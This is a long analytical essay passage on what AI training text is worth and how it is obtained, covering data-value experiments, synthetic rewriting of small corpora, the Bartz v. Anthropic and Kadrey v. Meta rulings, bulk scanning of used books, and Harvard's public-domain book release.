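Newspapers accounted for nearly all of the gain, and adding another 11 billion words of nonfiction improved the results almost not at all. The nonfiction was useful when it was the only addition, much like the second textbook in the tax example. Some of the gains may come from the extra training, since each of these models trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model. Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied, a skill that counted for less in the tests than the others. The opposite result on BoolQ suggests that the measured value of fiction depends a lot on the choice of test.

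The gain nearly vanished when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training from scratch. They thought the remaining difference might not be statistically significant. Either the model had already learned from so much text that more Norwegian hardly mattered, or its training set already contained similar material. Mistral hasn't disclosed enough about that set to tell which.

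Nearly the whole published output of a country thus comes to about 33 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the largest disclosed pretraining sets. It was valuable to a developer starting with 40 billion words, but much less so to one starting from a finished model. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas likewise argue that the value of any data depends on what the buyer already has and how they combine it. A seller may therefore get a better price from a small developer with a gap in its data than from a leading laboratory, even though the laboratory has more money.

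The Norwegian project also ended with an unplanned leave-out experiment. When some rights holders heard the results, they insisted on a narrower reading of the agreements that covered their newspapers, so the researchers could not release the base models. They removed about a billion words of those newspapers and trained new models, which did about as well as the old ones.

### Tests on the corpus's own subject

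In *Cloze Encounters* (2025), the Berkeley economists Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj tested whether models know a particular book better if it was in Books3, a collection of about 195,000 pirated books that circulated among AI developers. They took 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. From each they chose up to 100 short passages containing exactly one name, hid the name and asked six commercial and open models to fill it in, without saying which book the passage came from. No model averaged more than 17 correct answers in 100, and people get none.

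Directly comparing the two groups of books would be misleading, since pirates probably copy the books that people like and discuss. To avoid this problem, Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication. Books3 came from a pirate library most active between about 2012 and 2020, so it is far more likely to include a book from 2013 than one from 2022, for reasons that have little to do with the books themselves.

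By this method, including a book in Books3 raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.8 correct names per hundred, an increase of 23 percent on its average. GPT-4o gained 21 percent, Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model gained between 7 and 9 percent, and the smallest Llama model gained nothing. The effect was larger for less popular books, because a model can learn the characters' names in a famous novel from reviews, summaries and fan pages online, while the text of an obscure novel may be the only source.

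The legal scholar Matthew Sag objected, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, that the result comes from the method and from a very narrow definition of performance. The objection has some force, because recent books differ from older ones in more than their odds of piracy. People have had less time to write about them online, and a developer may have finished collecting text before they came out. The effect remained when Jia and Nagaraj controlled for popularity, but that doesn't settle the matter. Guessing names is also a poor measure of usefulness. Jia and Nagaraj go too far in saying that they refute Meta's claim that any single source has a negligible effect on performance. Meta's claim was about performance in general, and they showed an effect on what models know about the source.

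Still, the test detected an effect only because it was narrow. Suppose the archive of a defunct shipping line contains 2,000 facts recorded nowhere else. A benchmark of 10,000 questions on medicine, law and mathematics will probably include none of them, so a model that learned them all would score no higher. But an insurer with a claim against one of the line's old ships would see a large improvement in the model's answers. A small private corpus is useful mainly for facts that aren't widely known, which general benchmarks rarely test.

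Rare facts are therefore the main exception to near-zero marginal value. A model gains nothing from one more appearance of a fact that is already on thousands of web pages, but the first appearance of a fact could matter a great deal. However, models learn poorly from a single appearance, and *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) points out that they need hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it reliably. A small corpus has facts that a model lacks, but it states them too few times for the model to learn them reliably.

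### Rewriting one million tokens as 455 million

Yang and colleagues, the Stanford group, had a way around this. They started with 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, which totalled 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, then works as follows:

1. A language model, in this case GPT-4, reads one document and lists the people, places, ideas and other things that matter in it.
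2. The software picks two or three items from the list and has GPT-4 write a passage about how they are related in that document. GPT-4 has the document in front of it at this point, which reduces the risk that it will make things up.
3. The software repeats this for other pairs and triples. A document with 30 items on its list has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so a 5,000-token article can produce a very large number of different passages.
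4. A smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trains on all the passages. Some ordinary web text goes into the mix so that the model keeps its general abilities.

The output came to 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the original. Yang and colleagues then tested the model on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the documents. They gave the model the title and author with each question, but not the document itself. Llama 3 got 39.5 percent right before this training and 56.2 percent after it. Random guessing would get 25 percent, and GPT-4, a much bigger model without this training, got 51.3 percent.

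Two simpler approaches did worse than EntiGraph. Training Llama 3 directly on the 1.3 million tokens lowered its score, perhaps because repeating a narrow set of texts so many times damaged its general command of English. Having GPT-4 paraphrase the documents repeatedly helped a little, but the gains grew so slowly that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, up to 455 million tokens.

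Yang and colleagues suggest that rewriting helps, even though it adds no new facts, because it states connections that the original only implies. A document might connect A with B in one chapter and B with C in another. A model that trains on the document learns both connections but often misses the link between A and C. A passage about A and C states that link. Rewriting can't supply what doesn't follow from the original, so they expect the gains to level off eventually.

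The training carried over to other tasks. After further training to follow instructions, the model could summarise an article from its title and author alone, and compare two articles even though no synthetic passage had covered both. When asked for longer summaries, it covered more of the important points and made only a few more errors, while the model trained on the raw documents mostly added false claims.

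*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same method and experiment as a way for a model to acquire knowledge from small corpora. It uses synthetic text to get a few specific documents into the model at all, whereas Roberts and colleagues used rewritten web pages to stretch an already large supply of text.

This is mostly good news for owners of small corpora, because a million tokens used to be too few to train on and can now be enough. But the price per million tokens becomes a poor guide to the buyer's total cost, because the buyer also pays to have the text rewritten. Even at a hypothetical $1 per million tokens, generating the 455 million tokens would cost $350 for each million tokens of original text, more than four times the $80 per million that a $10 novel costs. Size also matters less, since a buyer gains little from a second archive with the same facts.

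It is unclear how well this would work on small companies' archives, because the test documents were finished, edited writing. A chat log is full of half-sentences and references to conversations nobody wrote down, and a model that has to explain how two items in it are related may well invent something.

### Looking documents up instead of training on them

A buyer can get answers from a set of documents without training a model on them. With retrieval, software searches the documents for each question and gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. Yang and colleagues compared retrieval with their method on the same 4,609 questions.

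| Model and method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, documents closed | 39.5 percent |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the synthetic text, documents closed | 56.2 percent |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4 percent |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the synthetic text, with retrieval | 62.6 percent |
| GPT-4, documents closed | 51.3 percent |
| GPT-4 with the right document in full | 86.1 percent |

Training on synthetic text achieved 80 percent of the improvement that retrieval did, which is impressive for a model working from memory. But retrieval needed neither synthetic text nor a training run, which is a reason to use it instead. When the model already had retrieval, training added only about two points. A stronger model given the right document did much better than any version of the small one.

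The experiment favoured retrieval, though, because the questions named the article and its author, and the search software found the right article 99.6 percent of the time. Few people who search a company's email know which message they want. Retrieval also works less well when the answer is spread over thousands of documents, as with the question of how a firm usually treated customers who paid late. Training might work better for such questions, but the experiment didn't test them.

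An owner who offers retrieval keeps the documents, can update them, and can charge for continuing access and cut off a customer who stops paying. Selling text for training usually brings a single payment, and the owner cannot easily get the text back out of the model afterwards. A buyer who can get retrieval cheaply has little reason to pay much more for the right to train, unless it wants the knowledge or skill built into a model that it sells to everyone.

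### The cost of writing it again

Kandpal and Raffel valued training text by its replacement cost, meaning what a developer would have to pay people to write an equal amount from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word:

$3.85 ÷ (30 words × 60 minutes) ≈ $0.0021

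At 0.8 words per token, it is about $1,700 per million tokens. A 100,000-word novel would cost $214 to write.

The paper uses deliberately low numbers to avoid accusations of exaggeration. By its method, the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing. By the same method, the paper itself should have taken about two hours to write, but according to a footnote it took considerably longer.

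Even so, for each of the 64 models studied, released between 2016 and 2024, writing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run. For GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much. The cost would have exceeded 10 percent of annual revenue at eight of ten organisations that had trained large models, and total annual revenue at three. At the same rate, a 33-trillion-token set would cost about $56 billion to write.

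Kandpal and Raffel used these figures to argue that developers owe writers a lot of money. The figures are less helpful as a guide to prices, because the cost of writing a text has no necessary connection with what it adds to a model. Replacement cost does set an upper limit on the price of ordinary text, since a buyer could hire writers instead. By this method, the five years of chat at a firm of twenty would cost only $27,000 to replace, but hired writers couldn't reproduce it because they don't know what happened at the firm. For text that records real events, the upper limit is its value to the buyer.

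### Whether a value near zero rules out payment

In the authors' lawsuit, Meta argues that one book adds almost nothing to a model, and also that no market for licensing books as training data can form. Meta says a model needs so much text that a developer would have to license a huge number of works. Because individual authors usually hold the rights, this would take hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations, perhaps millions, and each would cost more than the book is worth as training data. Meta adds that blog posts, emails and code would be even harder to license, and that its own talks with publishers in 2022 and 2023 failed because the publishers lacked the rights, had too few titles or wanted too much money.

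The obvious reply is that a large collection of books is valuable, and its value must come from the individual books. Meta's staff described books as the best resource they could think of. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that books are so useful because they are long, consistent and well written, which helps a model work with large amounts of text at once. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology, and said that if the works are as necessary as the companies say, they will find a way to pay. He still ruled for Meta, because these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments.

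The reply is right about value but doesn't show that buyers would pay for it. A buyer deciding on one more book compares its price with what it adds, which is close to nothing if a million similar books are available. Likewise, each of the two tax textbooks has a Shapley value of 3.5 points, but a developer who already has one would pay nothing for the other. Someone who owned both could withhold them together and ask for the value of the pair. The price therefore depends heavily on who bargains, because a publisher or a collecting society can threaten to withhold a whole category, while an author alone can withhold only one book.

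Even then, $100 million spread over a collection the size of Books3 is only about $510 a book, and negotiating a separate contract for each book could easily cost that much. This seems to me the strongest part of Meta's argument, because it holds even if books are valuable. But it rests on the cost of making many deals, and a company needs only one deal with an owner who holds a whole archive.

Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, accept that a single work in a huge training set is often worth close to nothing. They argue that owners should trade whole collections, which can be valuable for their careful selection, clear provenance, exclusivity or recent material. They also propose that software agents negotiate for owners, which would make small deals cheaper, but they expect this to work worst for large bodies of interchangeable text. Kandpal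 and Raffel suggest paying writers a share of a model's revenue, which would spare smaller developers an upfront bill they can't afford.

Some people don't accept that contributing to a model's value creates a debt. Kandpal and Raffel disagree, but they illustrate the objection with an engineer who reads a blog post about a programming language, makes the company's software much faster and gets a promotion. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger money. The comparison works best for text that is already public, because the owner of a private archive can refuse to hand it over.

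Meta's brief contains some support for such owners. It describes newer strategy documents in which the company considered licensing as a "surgical lever" to get small amounts of necessary data that it couldn't obtain otherwise. Meta's economic expert, Michael Sinkinson, also noted that developers may pay for access to curated or private text even when copyright law doesn't require a licence, as one did for a collection of public-domain legal opinions.

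## Printed books bought, scanned and licensed for training

A developer that wants the text of a book rarely has to ask the author, because it can buy a copy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began buying millions of printed books in 2024, cut them apart and scanned them, and a federal judge ruled in 2025 that this was lawful. Amazon now scans books the same way in a Las Vegas warehouse, and many booksellers suspect that AI companies are behind the large orders they have received in 2026. Anyone hoping to license old titles as training text therefore competes with the price of a used copy.

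### Project Panama

Anthropic started with pirated books, according to Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3 and then about five million files from Library Genesis (LibGen), a much larger pirate library. In 2022 the company downloaded another two million from a similar collection. Dario Amodei wanted to avoid what he called the "legal/practice/business slog" of getting books properly.

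Anthropic's staff later became less keen on pirated books for legal reasons. When the company stopped training on them, its models suffered a "performance hit", as Alsup wrote in the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), and it looked for books at least as good. The size of the hit isn't public, but losing the books as a group had a noticeable effect, even though one book makes no measurable difference on general benchmarks.

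In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. His team then wrote to distributors and retailers about buying printed copies in bulk. One supplier was Better World Books, a marketplace where libraries and individuals sell used books, according to the technology news site 404 Media, as quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.

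Anthropic's executives had discussed what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen, and how likely they were to find each one for sale. Purchasing staff kept a database of the books they wanted but did not have. The company relied heavily on ISBNs, the numbers publishers have used since 1970 to identify each edition of a book. It wanted each book only once, because its engineers had found that training on several copies of a text made the model memorise it and perform worse.

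Anthropic's contractors cut the bindings off the books, trimmed and scanned the pages, and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and searchable text. Engineers then browsed the collection by language, subject and author, chose subsets for particular models, and removed headers, page numbers and repeated text. The subsets included only a fraction of the scanned books, but Anthropic kept all the scans in a library it meant to store forever.

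The project's internal name, Project Panama, became widely known in January 2026, when a judge unsealed more of the case documents. *Anthropic is "destructively scanning" millions of books* (Bruggeman, 2026) quotes a memo in which the company wrote that it wanted its models to learn "how to write well" instead of "low-quality internet speak". The company also wrote in the memo, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

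The court records are vague about quantities. Alsup put the purchases at "millions of print books" for "many millions of dollars". *Bartz v. Anthropic parties fight over production of datasets spreadsheet* (2025), on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, reports that Anthropic told the court it had spent tens of millions of dollars compiling its set of scanned books. *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), an account on the Chinese business site Huxiu narrated by one of the books, gives the scanning rate as 500,000 to 2 million volumes in six months.

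If the total was three million books of 125,000 tokens each, Anthropic got about 375 billion tokens, or 1 percent of the largest disclosed pretraining set. According to Alsup, the company went to this effort because it had come to see books as the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model. It could have done without them, but would have spent more on staff writers, engineers to improve bad text, and computing.

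### The bulk orders of 2026

Used-book dealers have reported unusual orders for most of 2026. EcommerceBytes, a news site for online sellers, quoted a dealer who had received one order for about 62 books, mostly in foreign languages, from a Canadian company called Zoom Books. The dealer also said that automated orders through the marketplace Alibris had not slowed since January. In Europe, buyers bought hundreds of books at a time, mostly nonfiction on unrelated subjects, and usually sent them to the United States or Canada, according to Rare Book Monthly's *Who Is Suddenly Buying Large Numbers of Old Books?* (2026). Toohey (2026) wrote in *AI companies are buying up old books* that one bookseller's sales rose from about 20 books a week to hundreds after April, and that the buyers seemed not to care about the price.

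Public suspicion of AI companies grew in July, when 404 Media published *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*, about a service advertised by ISBNdb, a firm that sells a database of book details. ISBNdb offered to find between 1,000 and 1 million printed books for a developer and to keep the developer's name secret. It wrote on its sales page that "'AI company destroys two million books' is not a headline that generates sympathy."

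The pitch was that books are edited, specialised and often not online, and that a book printed before 2022 can't contain chatbot prose. The last advantage is real, but every old book shares it, so it makes used books in general more attractive without giving the seller of any one title much bargaining power.

Nine days later ISBNdb took the page down. According to 404 Media, the company said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page had been "a test of market interest". The figure of 1,000 to 1 million books, which many later articles repeated, therefore comes from an advertisement, not from a record of orders.

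Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, describes a real request emailed to dealers in the Netherlands, including Pieter de Vries, who sells old and rare books in Haarlem. A company called 2077AI wanted quotes for 3,001 titles, listed by ISBN, with shipping to China. Most were academic books published in 2020 and 2021 by houses such as Elsevier, Wiley and Oxford University Press. De Vries and several colleagues took the email for spam. The publication dates would suit a buyer looking for recent scholarship from just before chatbots became widespread, but the email never mentioned AI, and 2077AI did not answer Sataua's questions.

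The evidence that Zoom Books buys for AI companies is weaker. The company told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that it buys books for its ordinary recycling and trading business. A seller quoted by EcommerceBytes similarly thought Zoom was growing into a huge clearinghouse and filling out its catalogue with slow-selling titles. The Atlantic's *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026) called it very possible that AI companies were the final buyers, but concluded in August that nobody knew how many of the orders came from them.

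*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) follows an order for about 1,000 books that a bookseller received in July through Biblio, a marketplace that hides buyers' names. 404 Media had the seller put an Apple AirTag tracker in one of the books. The book flew from California to Milwaukee, sat for about two weeks in a distributor's warehouse near Kenosha, Wisconsin, and went by road to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon workers there said they cut the spines off books and scan the pages.

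Maiberg's interview with a warehouse worker, *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (2026), suggests that the buyer wants nearly everything. The worker had unpacked library discards, books from the University of London, papers presented to the British Parliament, German and Russian books, and whole pallets of Japanese ones, many still sealed. At the next station, staff scanned the barcodes to weed out duplicates and books they didn't need. According to a passage by Maiberg that FlowingData quotes, booksellers suspect that AI companies are working through the list of all ISBNs, because the very large orders never include rare books that lack one.

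Amazon said only that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". The scans are probably training data, since Amazon trains its own language models and few other uses would explain a warehouse that destroys books in dozens of subjects and languages to get their text. But the tracker is good evidence about only one order, and the buyers behind the others could be Amazon, its rivals or ordinary dealers.

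### Why buying a copy is enough

The fair use rule in American copyright law allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. In June 2025 Judge Alsup applied these factors separately to Anthropic's training, its scanning and its library of pirated books.

He found the training to be fair use. The models used the books to learn to write new text, and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work. He compared training to reading, saying that people pay to get a book but not each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing.

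The scanning needed its own justification because it copied each book in full, whether or not a model was trained on the copy. Anthropic had bought each volume and replaced it with a file that was easier to store and search, discarding the paper and keeping the file inside the company. Alsup therefore treated the file as the purchased book in a different format.

Destroying the paper originals made Anthropic's case easier, but Judge Alsup did not say that the law required it. He compared the case with earlier ones, including Google's scanning of library books, in which courts had accepted copying that left more copies than before. Toohey's statement that the judge found the method legal because Anthropic had destroyed the originals is therefore slightly too strong.

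Keeping the files in-house may matter more to the trade. A firm that scanned one copy and sold the file to ten developers would be multiplying and distributing copies, which Alsup's reasoning would not cover. Under this ruling, ten developers who want the same book without a licence must each buy and use up a paper copy, even though one scan could supply them all. That may help to explain why dealers keep receiving similar orders.

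Alsup ruled that using some pirated books for training did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million of them to build a permanent library that it could have paid for. In July 2025 he let the owners of books from LibGen and its sister collection sue as a group. In August Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A trial set for December could have cost it up to $150,000 for each of nearly 500,000 eligible books, according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. That maximum would have totaled about $75 billion, so Anthropic settled for 2 percent of it. Alsup first declined to approve the agreement and later gave it preliminary approval.

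The payment is about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees, but most of the books Anthropic pirated earned nothing. Anthropic's lawyers used an estimate of five million different works among the seven million files, so only about one in ten qualified. The official notice, *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*, limits payment to books with an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent whose owners registered them with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. The owners also had to register before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. An author and publisher who share the rights split the money, and an even split would leave the author about $1,500.

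### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

Authors can argue that a developer that trains on their books without a licence has deprived them of the licence fee. Some developers do pay for licences. Alsup noted that if Turvey had kept talking to publishers, he might have reached agreements, as another technology company soon did with a major publisher. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* suggests this may refer to deals that HarperCollins and Wiley made in 2024.

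This reply is circular. Anyone who copies without paying avoids a fee that the owner would have liked to charge, so if a court counted that fee as harm to the market, the market factor would favour the owner in every case. The owner is entitled to the fee only if the copying is not fair use, which is what the court is trying to decide.

Judge William Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market for training licences. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the authors' claim for lost licence fees on the same ground in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case over Meta's use of pirated books.

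This circularity doesn't always stop courts from counting lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court counted them against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, because publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying licences. Developers answer that Texaco's scientists used the articles for their ordinary purpose, while a language model does something new with a book. If judges agree, the existence of training licences won't help authors much, but if they disagree, each licence a publisher sells will strengthen later lawsuits against developers. Publishers therefore have a reason to accept a modest price for an early licence, and developers have a reason to buy used books instead.

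Chhabria was more convinced by another harm, which he called market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of competing novels, which could reduce sales of the originals without copying a line of them. He thought this argument would often defeat fair use, but the thirteen authors suing Meta lost because they had offered almost no evidence for it. Alsup had dismissed the same worry by comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write. The judges also disagreed about piracy. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by the training that followed, while Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use.

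Buying paper copies would not protect a developer from a dilution argument, because competing novels generated by its model would do the same harm whether it bought or pirated the original books. Chhabria's ruling binds only the parties to that case, so another author with sales figures could make the argument again.

Because Anthropic settled, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in *Bartz*. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware had already ruled the other way, against Ross, a company that copied Thomson Reuters's legal material to train a search tool. An appeals court took up that case the same year. Alsup did not follow the Delaware ruling because the tool competed directly with the material it had copied and produced no new writing. 404 Media reported in July that book publishers have since sued Google for training its Gemini models on copyrighted books. The law for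 scanned books therefore rests on one judge's opinion, which other judges are free to reject.

### Destroyed copies and unpaid authors

Even some people who profit from the destruction of books strongly dislike it. Fine Books Magazine's *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* reports an informal survey in which most booksellers found the sales distasteful, and one hated the idea of sending good books to be destroyed. The sales have also been very good for booksellers, who keep some stock for decades. One dealer called them "somewhat of a redemption for our 50 years of (arguably) irresponsible buying habits".

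Most of these books survive in other copies, so scanning one of several thousand paperbacks does not deprive readers of the book. The serious concern is books with very few copies left. Anthropic told Fortune that none of its programmes acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books. Buying by ISBN also gives some protection, because it excludes nearly everything printed before 1970. It does not protect scarce modern books, such as a small academic edition from 1985 with a dozen copies left, which a buyer who needs one copy of each title will want as much as any other. 404 Media described the book it tracked to Amazon as rare.

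Amazon may also waste books that it never scans. The worker Maiberg interviewed helped throw duplicates and unwanted titles into six-foot boxes next to the cutting machines. Colleagues said the books went back to the sellers, but the worker doubted that anybody would sort through them.

Authors object that they earn nothing from the sale of used copies. ISBNdb argued in its sales material, as summarised by TechSpot, that buying second-hand books takes no income from anyone because the books have already been sold once. That is true of the copy, and libraries and students rely on the same principle. But the author did not set a price for training a model that would share the book's lessons with hundreds of millions of people. Alsup accepted that authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies if the law had barred it from scanning paper ones, but he ruled that copyright gives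 them no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

Some of the money reaches authors, because many of the books in Amazon's warehouse were new, and a new book normally earns its author a royalty. But each developer buys only one copy of a book, so even if twenty developers bought every title, an author would get only twenty royalties per title.

### Three prices for the same text

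Each dollar paid for a 100,000-word book comes to $8 per million tokens. Anthropic spent "tens of millions" of dollars on "millions" of books, which suggests around $10 a book. The price would be $4 a book if it spent $20 million on five million books, and $45 if it spent $90 million on two million. These figures are rough because the reported amounts are vague, but the other routes cost so much more that the imprecision hardly matters.

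Developers and publishers seldom disclose the prices of licensed books. The best available proxy is $510 a book, the licensing budget Meta discussed divided by the number of books in Books3. Meta never spent the money this way, so the figure reflects only what one rich buyer was willing to consider.

| Route | Price per book | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Used copy, bought and scanned | about $10 ($4 to $45) | about $80 ($32 to $360) |
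| Licence, at Meta's discussed budget | $510 | $4,100 |
| Anthropic settlement, per eligible book | $3,000 | $24,000 |
| Anthropic settlement, spread over all seven million pirated copies | $214 | $1,700 |

The settlement paid for past downloading, so it is not a licence price, though authors will probably quote it as one. Anthropic paid 300 times the roughly $5 million it would have cost to buy the 500,000 eligible books instead of pirating them.

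The gap between the first two rows is the problem for anyone with a backlist (older titles that a publisher still sells). Suppose a small publisher has 2,000 old titles. A developer can buy them all from used-book dealers and have them cut and scanned for about $20,000, and the publisher receives nothing. At $510 a title, the publisher would be asking for just over $1 million. Offering clean electronic files would save the developer only the cost of scanning, which is low. The publisher can't credibly offer exclusivity either, since the developer's rivals can buy the same books.

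A licence also protects a developer if the courts later turn against scanning without permission. If the developer sees a 5 percent chance of eventually paying $3,000 for each book it scanned that way, the expected cost is $150 a book. Adding the $10 saved on buying and scanning, a licence would be worth up to about $160 a title. To justify paying $510, the developer would have to put the chance at about one in six. The publisher's bargaining position would improve a great deal if an appeals court adopted Chhabria's view of dilution, and would be poor if one adopted Alsup's.

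Buying and scanning a book does not permit every use of it. Alsup stressed that users of Claude never saw the authors' text, and wrote that infringing output would make for a different case. A developer that wants its chatbot to look up a current medical handbook and show the relevant page to a doctor probably needs a licence for that, whatever it is allowed to do in training. Publishers of reference books and textbooks are better placed to sell such access than publishers of old novels.

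Only owners of text that the used-book trade can't supply still have an advantage. A developer can't order an unpublished manuscript or an in-house report by ISBN, and it will struggle to buy a book whose surviving copies are all in libraries.

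## Digitised library collections and the proof of rights

Many of the books that survive only in libraries are out of copyright, so anyone may train on them once somebody has scanned them. In June 2025 Harvard released the text of 983,004 such volumes, about 242 billion tokens, for free. Other groups have assembled free collections up to eight times larger. A library can therefore hardly charge for the text of its old books, but it controls who may scan them and when. It may also have a reliable record of who owns the rights, which many sellers of text lack.

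### Harvard's million scanned volumes

Google began digitising Harvard Library's books in 2006 for Google Books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes how the Institutional Data Initiative, a team at Harvard Law School Library, later retrieved the files. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes, but most weren't ready to download, and the team had to ask Google to convert them first. Collecting everything took at least 15 days. The team could not retrieve about 71,000 volumes and suspects that Google had listed some of them without scanning them.

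The files that did arrive cover 394 million pages in more than 250 languages, and roughly half the text is not in English. About 60 percent of the volumes date from between 1820 and 1920. Literature is the largest subject, followed by law.

The text comes to 248 billion tokens with OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer and 312 billion with Mistral's Mixtral tokenizer. At a given price per million tokens, the collection could therefore cost about a quarter more if the parties used Mixtral's count. The 242 billion tokens that Harvard released equal 0.7 percent of DeepSeek's pretraining set.

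### Repeated books and misread pages

Libraries own several editions of the same book. To find these repeats, the Harvard team used software that cuts each text into overlapping strips of seven characters and reduces them to one short code, so that nearly identical texts tend to get the same code. The team discarded matches between books that were in different languages or differed in length by 15 percent or more. In a hand check of 100 groups of matches, 97 percent were right. The search found 41,366 surplus volumes, 3.8 percent of the collection. The team kept them and listed their barcodes, since a historian may want to compare two editions that a developer would merge.

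Misread text is a bigger problem. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns a picture of a page into text. It handles plain prose well but tables, maps and sheet music badly. Two automatic quality scores averaged about 88 out of 100, but they differed by around 10 points on books from the 18th and 20th centuries, which the team couldn't fully explain. The software also copies the layout of the page, so the raw text has hyphens inside words and page numbers between sentences.

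To repair this, the team had a language model label lines from 5,000 sample pages as headings, paragraphs, page numbers and so on. They then trained a much smaller program to imitate those labels, which it matched 71 percent of the time, and wrote rules that used its predictions to join paragraphs. The program processed 18 billion lines in about five days on a single Apple computer. It missed most of the page numbers and running heads, finding fewer than 12 million on 335 million pages.

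*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version of the collection that labels material instead of deleting it. The labels mark indexes and title pages, the language of each paragraph, and any paragraph that also appears elsewhere in the collection. Of the 1.39 billion paragraphs, 124 million are repeats. Deleting every repeat, as developers often do with web pages, would leave gaps in books that quote other books. The new version does omit page numbers, running heads and pages scanned twice, and at 217 billion tokens it is a tenth smaller than the original.

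Lowry-Duda and colleagues also measured how well a small modern model could predict each paragraph, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The typical 17th-century book scored about 2.5, a mid-19th-century one 1.4 and a mid-20th-century one 1.0. The score is a rough measure of how much a model could learn from a corpus, but it doesn't separate unfamiliar English from misread letters, and old books have more of both.

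The most obvious users of Harvard's books are people who specifically want old text. TypewriterLM, a model of English as people wrote it before 1913, got 97.7 percent of its 54 billion training tokens from them. Talkie-1930, a larger model of English up to 1930, also uses them. K2-V2, a general-purpose model, was trained on them late in its development because they are long documents, which are scarce on the web.

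### Rights, and the terms of the release

Checking the copyright status of a million books by hand would have taken a huge amount of work, but HathiTrust, a nonprofit that stores scans for more than 200 libraries, had already done most of it. It had a copy of Harvard's scans under the same barcodes, so a program could look up each volume in HathiTrust's rights database.

HathiTrust listed 983,510 of the volumes as out of copyright or free of restrictions and 16,902 as in copyright. The status of another 75,353 was unknown, mostly because HathiTrust had no record of them. The team released only the first group, minus about 500 volumes with no usable text.

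Even this careful check doesn't clear the books in every country. American copyright in an old book typically lasts 95 years from publication, while most European copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death. A novel published in 1925 by an author who died in 1970 has been in the public domain in the United States since 2021 but will stay in copyright in France until the end of 2040. Some of the volumes HathiTrust cleared are in the public domain only in the United States, and the Harvard team leaves users to make their own legal checks.

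The text of the Institutional Data Initiative's *Institutional Books 1.0* is free, but the early-access terms forbid commercial use and redistribution. A company that wants to train a model on the books must contact the Initiative first. Users also agree to cover Harvard's losses if they infringe someone's rights. The team withheld the page images but offered to share them with researchers and libraries.

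Because the books are out of copyright, these conditions are only a contract with the people who clicked to accept them. If one of those people posted the files elsewhere, Harvard could claim breach of contract, but it would have no copyright claim against the next person to download them.

A forum user called PatentPilotAI (2025), in *License discussion*, predicted that the big AI companies would take the data anyway and that everyone else would avoid it. The Initiative replied that the final version would have a permissive licence, and that it hoped early access would help establish better norms between libraries and developers. The criticism has some force, because the Common Pile and the German Commons both exclude text under noncommercial licences. Harvard's temporary terms therefore keep its version out of two public collections that would otherwise suit it.

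### Three open collections and how they check licences

Common Corpus, the Common Pile and the German Commons each combine text from dozens of sources, including libraries. Their compilers accept works that are out of copyright and works whose owners have granted an open licence, but they differ in how far they trust the licence label on a file.

Kandpal and colleagues, who built the Common Pile, worry about "license laundering", in which somebody reposts a work they don't own under a licence the owner never granted. They took text only from sources where they were confident that the rights holder had supplied the licence. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, which signal a standard licence for free reuse. A marker may apply to only one photograph on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those whose whole content was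 openly licensed.

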